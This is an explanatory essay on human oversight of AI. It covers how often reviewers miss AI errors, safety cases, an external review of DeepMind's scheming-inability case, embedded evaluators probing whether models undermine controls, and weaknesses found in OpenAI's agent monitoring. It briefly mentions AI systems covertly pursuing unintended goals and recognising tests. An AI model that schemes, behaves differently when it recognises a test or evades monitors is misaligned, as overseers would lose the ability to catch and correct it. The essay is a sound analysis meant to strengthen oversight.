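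Anthropic also tested people on commands it knew to be dangerous. According to the software vendor Hyrax, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, which is a PFD of about 86%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for automatic approval, so it had an interest in this result, and a full comparison would also need the share of safe commands that the testers and the classifier each wrongly blocked. Still, the decline within a session is consistent with fatigue. Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, since they reject 39% of the agent's plans.

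*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than others. The sample was not representative and respondents may have misreported their habits, but few have a reason to overstate how often they skip close review.

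Approval requests can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review was a contributing factor in 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

Errors in finished code are hard to catch for a different reason, because the code may look complete and pass its tests. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and in the other two contained a defect that the checks did not reveal. The instructions said that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, a PFD of 61%.

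Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they had missed the hidden defect, so an organisation cannot find its weak overseers by asking how confident they are. Time spent on the task was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, although fixing a defect itself takes time. Programming skill also mattered, with advanced programmers fixing 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

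### Do explanations, warnings or training help?

Later evidence supports Green's doubts about explanations. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports a randomised experiment with clinicians from 13 American states. A systematically biased AI model reduced their diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Accuracy still fell by about 9 points when clinicians were shown which parts of an image had influenced the model, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

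A clearer display can create false assurance. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people checked AI agents' work using a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

Warnings may work for a short time. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. Practice may explain part of that gain, but it still supports telling overseers promptly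 what they missed, as airports do. In the recruitment experiment, taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand increased the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by 13%.

The evidence on training is limited. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Half received language-model advice that contained serious errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the half whose advice did not contain those errors. Training therefore did not fully protect the physicians from the errors. It may still have helped, but the trial could not show this because it had no untrained group.

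Another option is to hide the AI's output where it is likely to mislead. The knee study estimated that this would cut automation bias by 41.7%, but the estimate came from recombining answers from the two rounds, not from testing the method on clinicians. A later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that hiding outputs helped when the person was better than the AI, but was worse than showing them when the AI was better. An organisation would have to measure how well both the person and the AI perform before using this method.

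All these remedies have been recommended without enough evidence that they work. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* examined reviews of the field and found that the reviews generally recommended remedies without assessing their effectiveness.

### Why some oversight succeeds

Part of the contrast between the Swedish MASAI trial and the experiments where oversight failed comes from what they measured. MASAI measured results across all women, and the AI was right for most of them. The experiments measured only how people did when the AI's suggestions were wrong. The knee study allows both measurements, and its clinicians look successful by overall accuracy but rather weak by PFD. A hospital needs overall accuracy to decide whether to buy a tool, and PFD to decide how far to rely on its radiologists to catch the tool's errors.

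The settings also differ in how easily a person can check the AI's output. Sánchez suggests that AI support works better when checking takes little effort. A radiologist can look at a highlighted area and judge it, but checking a fluent written diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. This would explain why screening improved and diagnostic reasoning did not, though nobody has tested it directly. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologists who followed wrong ratings could also see the mammograms.

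It also matters whether the person forms an independent view. In MASAI, a radiologist had to read every mammogram, including those the AI considered low-risk. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, went further. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and that the AI could then send a case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. The AI could therefore add a suspicion but could not lead the radiologists to dismiss one during their first reading.

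The amount of checking has to be realistic. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. A developer who faces hundreds of permission requests has the same problem, and would have a better chance of checking them properly if there were fewer and each showed its consequences.

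Finally, the error has to be visible to the overseer. Programmers noticed failed checks readily and missed most defects that passed them.

Working with AI can also weaken the skills people need to oversee it. When working without AI, 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared the months before and after, so changes in the patients could explain the fall. The result is still a reason to keep measuring how well overseers perform without AI.

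### Checklists or experiments

An auditor deciding whether an organisation meets its legal duty of oversight faces all these difficulties at once. In their paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues describe options ranging from simple checklists to full experiments.

A checklist turns Article 14 of the AI Act into items that an auditor can tick, such as whether someone has told the overseers about automation bias and whether they have had adequate training. This is quick and inexpensive, but no list is complete, since an auditor could always add items on shift lengths, skills or working conditions. An overseer can also satisfy every item and still catch few errors. The physicians misled by the language model had completed their 20 hours of training, and the clinicians in the knee study had been warned about relying on the tool.

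In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect errors, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs. This measures effectiveness directly, but a small company may not have people who know how to design and interpret such studies. Results from one setting may not apply in another. Langer and colleagues also consider it unclear how often to repeat the test, for example whether to do so after a software update or a change of staff.

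Some duties are hard to test by either method because people disagree about the right answer. Fairness has several definitions that cannot all hold at once, so an auditor may not be able to say which of a recruitment tool's outputs are errors. Testing the tool with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name partly avoids this problem, because different results for the two CVs are hard to defend under any definition.

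Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. But oversight that does not work can still clearly pass a checklist, so the decision to add an experiment should depend instead on how much risk reduction the organisation claims. If it claims none, a checklist and a count of the errors that the reviewer adds may be enough. If it claims that reviewers catch 90% of errors, it should have to show that they caught at least 30 seeded errors without a miss, or had only a few misses in a longer test. For a claim of 99%, the minimum without a miss should be 300. A provider could run the large experiment once on behalf of many hospitals, and each hospital could then run a smaller one with its own radiologists on its own night shifts.

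## Deciding whether to accept the remaining risk

Suppose the hospital with 2,000 bleeds a year runs a test with 61 seeded errors, and its radiologists miss two. Their measured PFD is about 3%, and the hospital can be 95% confident that the true figure is below 10%. Someone, perhaps the medical director, must then decide whether to keep using the tool, and sign the decision.

### What the person who signs needs

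The director needs an estimate of the remaining risk and of its uncertainty. The tool misses about 100 bleeds a year, and the radiologists wrongly dismiss about ten correct flags:

best estimate: 10 + 100 × 0.033 ≈ 13 missed bleeds a year

cautious estimate: 10 + 100 × 0.10 = 20 missed bleeds a year

The hospital's target is no more than 20. The cautious estimate leaves no margin, but a director who saw only the best estimate would think there was a comfortable one.

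Both figures depend on the assumptions that the radiologists do as well on an ordinary night as they did in the test, that the seeded errors were as hard to spot as real ones, and that the tool still misses 100 bleeds. If a software update raised the number of missed bleeds to 130, the cautious estimate would be 23.

The director also needs to know which measures the staff rejected, and why. Suppose they rejected a second reading of all unflagged scans because £240,000 a year was too expensive. At best, the second reading would catch the three or so bleeds that the radiologists still overlook. If one missed bleed in five causes a lasting injury, preventing an injury this way costs about £366,000, or 1.8 times the £207,000 value that HSE put on one. That fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the cost is hardly grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so the director should send the proposal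 back. A shortage of radiologists might be a better reason to reject the second reading, if it would delay urgent scans elsewhere.

Finally, the director should know who bears the risk. The hospital saves reading time, but the risk is to patients with small bleeds and perhaps to those scanned at night. If 10 of the 13 missed bleeds occur on night shifts, the hospital has a serious problem that better staffing might solve, and the director can't see it from the yearly total.

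### Documenting one oversight measure

Manheim and Homewood offer a form with seven fields for describing a measure of oversight or control. The hospital might complete it like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Oversight or control | A radiologist reads every scan that the tool does not flag |
| Time-scope and type | While the system is in use; human control |
| Purpose and risks mitigated | Bleeds that the tool misses, about 100 a year |
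| Human involvement | One radiologist reads the whole scan, may overrule the tool, and signs the report |
| Feasibility conditions | Enough time for each scan; training on the current version of the tool; a report that arrives while treatment can still help |
| Failure modes | Trusting the tool's silence; tiredness; reading too fast because only one unflagged scan in 160 shows a bleed; bleeds too faint for both tool and radiologist |
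| Review plan | A seeded-error test every year and after each software update, run by someone outside the reading room |

Manheim and Homewood list typical failure modes, such as boredom and loss of skill, to help people fill it in. They stress that having a human in the loop does not by itself show meaningful supervision. The organisation has to argue, in documents that the public or outside reviewers can read, that the measure is sufficient for the risk. Otherwise outsiders cannot distinguish the claim from "safety-washing".

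The form has no field for how often the measure fails, so it could be identical for an excellent radiologist and a careless one. The hospital should add this field and record two misses in 61 seeded errors, and a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 10% with 95% confidence.

### How a safety case argues, and how a reviewer attacks it

A safety case connects such documents to the decision. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports those with evidence. The hospital's main claim might be that the service misses no more than 20 bleeds a year, which would follow from three others:

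- The tool misses no more than 100 bleeds a year.
- The radiologists overlook no more than 10% of those.
- They wrongly dismiss no more than ten correct flags.

If all three are true and the service cannot miss a bleed in any other way, the main claim follows by arithmetic. The second condition needs its own support, since a report could get lost on its way to the ward. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step of an argument to be strict enough that anyone who accepts the smaller claims has to accept the larger one.

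They also distinguish a measurement from the claim it is used to support. The hospital measured two misses among 61 seeded errors, but its claim has to be about real errors. A sceptical reviewer would ask whether the result would have been just as likely if the claim were false. If the seeded bleeds were unusually easy to see, radiologists who miss 30% of real errors could also have passed.

A specific doubt like this is called a defeater. Other possible defeaters are that the radiologists recognised the test scans, or that the hospital has since updated the tool. In a finished case, the hospital has either refuted each defeater or openly accepted it as a residual risk. A reviewer can also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the main claim does not hold. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend challenging a case in these ways because they consider complacency and confirmation bias the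 main dangers in this work.

The signer has to judge both how safe the service is and how confident to be in that answer. Suppose the director is 95% sure that the radiologists overlook 10% of the tool's misses, but thinks that if this is wrong they overlook half:

0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 60 = 22 missed bleeds a year

The doubt alone puts the expected total above the target.

Some arguments leave less room for doubt than others. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like an atomic bomb. Showing that the core contains too little fissile material is a much stronger argument than calculating that an explosion is unlikely. An argument that depends on a person's vigilance cannot be this strong, because there is always some chance that the person will fail.

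### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, where an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm this way. It argued that a model would need both exceptional stealth and awareness of its own situation to do so, and that tests showed Gemini was not capable enough.

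Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed DeepMind's safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns, to avoid groupthink. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out for themselves how the model might cause severe harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three counter-cases. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

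Much of the information they needed was missing. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case covered "internal deployment", but they could not tell whether this meant a small research team or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They also could not find out whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment.

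The test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, so they provided less evidence than nine independent tests would have. DeepMind itself listed several defeaters, but it neither estimated the risk they left nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

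One counter-case concerned DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had assumed that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, and that AI would face oversight at least as good. Barrett and colleagues objected that DeepMind had not specified practical details such as who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene and who can shut it down. It also gave no evidence that its reviewers were effective. Review is likely to weaken as AI produces more work and people come to trust it. If AI also helps to write the software that monitors it, the monitoring is no longer an independent safeguard.

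The counter-case shows that DeepMind had not justified its reliance on oversight, not that severe harm would occur. The review is limited because the team had little contact with DeepMind, which may hold unpublished evidence, and applied the standards of a deployment decision to what may have been only a research paper. Robin Bloomfield co-developed Assurance 2.0, the method the team used, so the team's favourable view of it is not independent. Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for publishing the case and regard its gaps as typical of the field.

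### Is overseeing AI like overseeing employees?

Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind's comparison of AI with employees supports the company's conclusion only if oversight of employees prevents severe harm, AI receives oversight at least as strict, and AI resembles people in the ways that matter for oversight. The comparison still has some appeal, because companies already let fallible people change important software and limit the danger by restricting access, having colleagues review changes and increasing responsibility gradually. The same measures are sensible for AI agents.

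Past incidents cast doubt on the record with employees. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, costing an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, though this is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that its case concerned deliberate deception. The reviewers' third example is stronger on this point, because a trader at the French bank Société Générale deliberately hid unauthorised bets that cost the bank €4.9 billion in 2008.

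The difference in scale matters even if AI agents are as trustworthy as employees. Suppose one software change in 100,000 is seriously harmful, whoever makes it, and reviewers miss 10% of these:

| | Changes per year | Harmful changes | Harmful changes that pass review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100,000 | 1 | One every ten years |
| AI agents | 10,000,000 | 100 | Ten every year |

The same reviewers would also have a hundredth of the time for each change, so they would probably miss more than 10%. Copies of one model can all fail at once, as cars running the same software can.

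AI is in some ways easier to oversee than an employee. A developer can record everything an agent does and test the same model thousands of times before giving it access to anything important, which no employer can do with a job applicant. But the tests are less informative if the model recognises them, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may do this more often than the company believes. Experience with employees can therefore suggest which safeguards to try, but it does not give a PFD for the people who review AI.

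### Who gives permission

A British nuclear operator has to convince the Office for Nuclear Regulation before it can run a reactor, and an American aircraft manufacturer needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before airlines can carry passengers in a new design. The company makes the argument, but someone outside it can refuse. For most AI in the EU, the company that makes the argument also accepts it:

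| Product | Who argues that it is safe enough | Who can refuse before use |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power station | Operator | Regulator |
| Airliner | Manufacturer | Regulator |
| Most medical AI in the EU | Manufacturer | Independent certification body |
| Recruitment software in the EU | Provider | Nobody outside the company, though an authority can act later |
| General-purpose AI model in the EU | Provider | Nobody outside the company, though the AI Office can question its assessment |

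Outside permission is valuable because a company that has invested heavily in a product has a strong incentive to believe it is safe. But outside permission doesn't guarantee safety. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating part of the work to Boeing's own employees. A regulator also needs experts who can understand the system, and they need enough time to review it. The DeepMind review took about four person-months for a single round of comments, which is a long time for a company that releases new models every few months.

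A company that decides for itself whether to accept the remaining risk can still have some internal checks on that decision. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to give the people they make responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's report on the Code. A risk officer who cannot see the test results, or who answers to the manager in charge of the launch, is a weak check on the decision to release.

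### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two of the leading developers let outsiders examine their work more closely. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. The six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and use its internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It also said evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

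Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The assessors may publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo may explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers will be able to tell whether it found no problems or lacked the access to find them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment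 Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests of model behaviour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

Access lets evaluators find things that nobody could learn from a published safety case. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents and found several new weaknesses. But access is not enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

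METR's dispute with Anthropic shows what a well-informed outsider can add. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

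METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, citing what it expected of future models. METR (2026) had made a similar complaint in May about Anthropic's February report. It accepted the company's conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

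Readers still cannot check METR's own reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement of evidence that METR itself says has several plausible interpretations. Unlike a nuclear regulator, METR can publish its disagreement but cannot stop a release.

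### The death in Tempe and the overseer's liability

When oversight fails, the overseer is often the person closest to the harm. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. The operator protects the technology and its maker by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. Tom Lawton and colleagues use "liability sink" for a similar legal problem, in which a doctor who relies on an AI recommendation is left liable for an error that began in the software.

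The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to do so, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip.

The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, overseeing its drivers ineffectively, and doing too little to keep them from growing complacent. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, switched off the car's original emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and rarely checked the recordings that showed whether drivers were paying attention. Its software sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Two other factors, according to the NTSB, were that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired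 by drugs and that Arizona had done too little to supervise the testing of such cars.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

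Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She had working controls, and a driver who was watching the road would probably have had time to brake. But Uber gave one person the tedious job of watching a car that usually drove itself, and did little to check whether its drivers were watching. Inattention was a predictable failure of this safeguard, and Uber was much better placed than any driver to reduce it. Vasquez was nevertheless the only one convicted in the criminal case.

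A hospital can avoid some of this unfairness when it accepts the risk. If the director signs an estimate of 13 missed bleeds a year, the hospital has predicted that competent radiologists will miss some, so it should not treat every miss as a personal failing. It may still discipline someone who approves scans without looking at them. The signed estimate also gives a radiologist evidence that the hospital knew of the risk and accepted it.

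### What disclosure can transfer

A deployer that has been told about the residual risk takes on some responsibility for it. If the supplier of a brain-scan tool warns that it often misses small bleeds, a hospital that leaves unflagged scans to an untrained junior doctor is at fault. To take on that responsibility, the hospital needs more than an overall accuracy figure. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a short statement, drawn from the full safety case, of why the system is safe, where it is suitable and how to use it. For the brain-scan tool, that would include miss rates for small bleeds and for different scanners, and the skill the supplier assumes the radiologist has.

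Disclosure does not relieve the supplier of its duty to make the product safer. The 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, the medical device standard, warned manufacturers not to count information for users as a reduction in risk. If the supplier only warns the hospital about a fault it could fix, it leaves the problem with the hospital, which is less able to solve it because it cannot retrain the model. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software, and the supplier, as the manufacturer, cannot use its contract with the hospital to exclude its liability to an injured patient.

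Telling the deployer about a risk also does not mean that the people who bear it have agreed to it. A supplier may inform an employer that its recruitment software passes 20% of men and 18% of equally qualified women. The employer can then refuse to buy the software, but the women who apply may never learn about the risk and so never get the chance to refuse it.

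## Checking that the remaining risk stays tolerable in use

The medical director signed off on about 13 missed bleeds a year for the service as it was that day. A year later, the hospital may have more patients, a new version of the tool, and radiologists who have come to trust it. Suppose scans increase by a fifth, an update makes the tool miss a tenth more bleeds, and the radiologists' probability of failure on demand (PFD) on the tool's misses rises from 3% to 10%.

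| Change | Missed bleeds per year |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| More scans only | 16 |
| Worse tool only | 13 (a rise of less than one) |
| Less attentive radiologists only | 20 |
| All three | 25 |

None of these changes would push the hospital over its limit of 20 on its own, and nobody has made an obvious mistake. Growth in patient numbers does not fully account for the excess, because the limit of 20 among 2,000 bleeds is 1%, and 25 among 2,400 is slightly more.

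A new use can also invalidate an assumption that the oversight depended on. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain. If the operator starts using the car to carry unaccompanied children, nobody on board can take over, although the car has not changed.

Other risks grow through repetition. Suppose an energy company's chatbot overstates a bill by £2 in one conversation out of 100. Customers lose a total of £200 a month if it handles 10,000 conversations and £200,000 if it handles ten million, but no single customer has much reason to complain.

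### Ten times the output, the same reviewers

Consider a company where five people review software changes written by AI agents. Each spends six hours a day on this, so together they have 1,800 minutes. The agents produce 180 changes a day, which leaves ten minutes per change. One change in 100 has a serious fault, and the reviewers miss 10% of those. Over 250 working days, the agents introduce 450 serious faults, and the reviewers miss 45.

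The agents' output then grows tenfold. The company can spread the same reviewers more thinly, check only some of the changes, or hire more people:

| Arrangement | Share of faults that get through | Faults that get through per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the growth | 10% | 45 |
| One minute for every change, if reviewers then miss half the faults | 50% | 2,250 |
| Ten minutes for one change in ten, none for the rest | 91% | 4,095 |
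| Ten minutes for every change, with 45 more reviewers | 10% | 450 |

Even with ten times as many reviewers, ten times as many faults get through. To return to 45 missed faults, the company would also need agents that make a tenth as many faults per change, or reviewers who miss only 1% of faults. If the company instead keeps the original five reviewers and makes every change wait for a full review, the queue grows by 1,620 changes a day. After a week the queue holds 45 days' work, and managers will be under pressure to let changes through.

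By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was similarly creating training environments, the tasks on which its models learn, faster than it could vet them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Automated checks flagged suspect environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false alarms. In April the company froze all changes for about a month and rebuilt its review process. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after someone had fixed them.

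Overworked reviewers may hand the work to another AI system. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do it. An organisation that still counts such a reviewer as an independent check is crediting a protection layer that no longer exists.

Attention and skill can fade even when the workload stays the same, especially if, as Gaube and colleagues point out, productivity targets reward people for accepting outputs quickly.

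### What each layer of oversight can detect

A radiologist who reads one scan at a time cannot see most of these changes. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight involves reviewing many cases together and changing the AI system, the task or the organisation. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

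| Layer | Example in the hospital | Drift it can detect | Drift it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist corrects a report | A sudden run of odd outputs | A slow rise in misses, or worse results for one group of patients |
| Systemic | A clinical safety officer studies monthly results | A changed model, rising workload, falling detection rates, unequal results | A new kind of error that nobody counts |
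| Compliance | A compliance officer checks use against the rules and reads patient reports | Unapproved uses, lapsed training, skipped tests | A decline that breaks no rule |

The layers have to pass information to each other. If three radiologists each notice one strange result and tell nobody, no one sees a pattern. Likewise, a safety officer who finds that the tool has become worse at spotting small bleeds needs to warn the radiologists that day, without waiting for the supplier to retrain it.

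Recruitment depends even more on the systemic layer. A working group in the seminar report by Langer and colleagues separated the risk of a bad individual match from aggregate risks such as long-term discrimination, which show up only across many applicants.

More layers can also make it unclear who is responsible. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring case with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility. Each measurement needs one named person who must act on it.

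### A monitoring plan with limits and actions

For the brain-scan service, an illustrative plan might look like this:

| Quantity | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged scans per radiologist per hour | More than 12 | The shift leader brings in another radiologist or postpones non-urgent scans |
| Share of scans the tool flags in a month | Outside 17–23% | The clinical safety officer looks for a change in software, scanners or patients |
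| Missed bleeds that come to light in later care | Seven in a quarter | The safety officer reviews each case and brings forward the next seeded-error test |
| Radiologists' misses in a test with 61 seeded errors | Three or more | The head of radiology has staff read each scan before seeing the tool's output, then repeats the test |
| Radiologists' misses in the same test | 19 or more | The medical director suspends the tool |
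| Tool version, scanner type or patient group | Any change | The compliance officer blocks the new version or use until the hospital has tested it |

Counting missed bleeds is a slow way to monitor the service. At 13 a year, the hospital expects about three in a quarter. Chance alone would produce seven or more in about one quarter out of 20. If the true rate doubled, the count would reach seven in only about half of quarters. The count could also lag, since the hospital may learn of a miss only when the patient returns.

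The share of scans that the tool flags is much quicker to measure. It is normally 20%, and with about 1,700 scans a month, it would fall outside the limits by chance only about once in 30 years. A result outside the limits gives the safety officer a reason to investigate, though it cannot show whether the service has become more dangerous.

The seeded-error test has a lower limit of three misses and an upper limit of nineteen. After three, the hospital can no longer be 95% confident that the radiologists' PFD is below 10%, which was the basis for accepting the risk. Nineteen would put the PFD at about 31% and the yearly total at 41 missed bleeds. The radiologists missed 40 before they had the tool, so switching it off should then make patients safer. Between the two limits, the service may well exceed its target of 20, but suspending the tool could increase the number of missed bleeds. In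 that range the hospital should add other measures, and if they fail, the director decides again whether to tolerate the risk.

Suspension can be partial. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor. The law may require suspension sooner. Once the AI Act's rules for deployers apply, a hospital must suspend a high-risk system and inform the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents more than a reasonable and acceptable risk.

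A suspension limit is useful only if the hospital can work without the tool, which requires enough radiologists with recent practice at reading scans unaided. The plan should also set a condition for restarting the tool, such as no more than two misses in a new test, so that the hospital doesn't restart it just because of a busy month.

### What aviation and medical devices add

A hospital cannot learn from its own figures that another hospital has already found an error. Airlines learned the danger of this in 1974. That autumn, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

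In 1976 the United States started the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect reports of near misses. NASA runs it, rather than the regulator that can punish pilots, and keeps reporters' identities confidential. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. People therefore have a reason to describe their own mistakes, and analysts can use the reports to warn the whole industry.

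Near misses are also much more common than accidents. At the brain-scan service, every bleed that the tool misses and a radiologist catches is a near miss. There are about 97 of these a year, compared with three bleeds that both the tool and the radiologist miss. If the tool's misses doubled, recorded catches would rise from about 24 to 48 per quarter, an increase that would be hard for the safety officer to overlook.

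But if the radiologists grew careless and missed half of the tool's errors, recorded catches would fall to about 12, and the tool would appear to have improved. Voluntary reports have this weakness everywhere, because nobody knows how many events people failed to notice or chose not to report. They are good for finding new hazards but cannot establish a rate, so the hospital still needs seeded errors.

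Makers of medical devices have less choice, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires them to collect data throughout a device's life and report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or sooner after a death. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. This duty is the closest to drift monitoring, because it applies before any single incident is serious. It still depends on a doctor recognising that the device contributed. A doctor may attribute a patient's decline to the bleed itself and never check whether the tool flagged the scan.

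AI developers have no equally established system, though some publish reports of their own incidents. METR (2026) described two near misses in its own security. In March, attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public AI models, and in May they tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes no sensitive information leaked, but it still increased its spending on security. Manheim and Homewood warn that companies have an incentive to hide failures, or not to search hard for them, and see this as a reason not to let firms keep accidents secret.

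### When agents act faster than people can review

An agent can complete thousands of actions before anyone reads a near-miss report or the monthly figures, so these help with the next case rather than the current one. Albu (2026) reported in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that Britain's financial regulator is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale.

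Suppose a company's agent makes 10,000 payments a day, of which ten are wrong. Checking every payment would take about 333 hours of work a day, at two minutes each. The company has four options that take less work, and it can combine them.

The bank could require human approval only for payments it cannot reverse. If 200 of the 10,000 daily payments go to accounts from which the bank cannot recover money, one clerk can check them in about seven hours. The clerk will miss some errors, and the software may wrongly class a payment as reversible. The other 9,800 payments are safe only if someone finds each mistake while the bank can still recall the money, which may be for only one day.

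Sampling is better for measuring errors than for stopping them. If clerks check a random 1% of payments after they are made, the agent will make on average 100 wrong payments, over about ten days, before the clerks see one. This assumes they recognise the error immediately.

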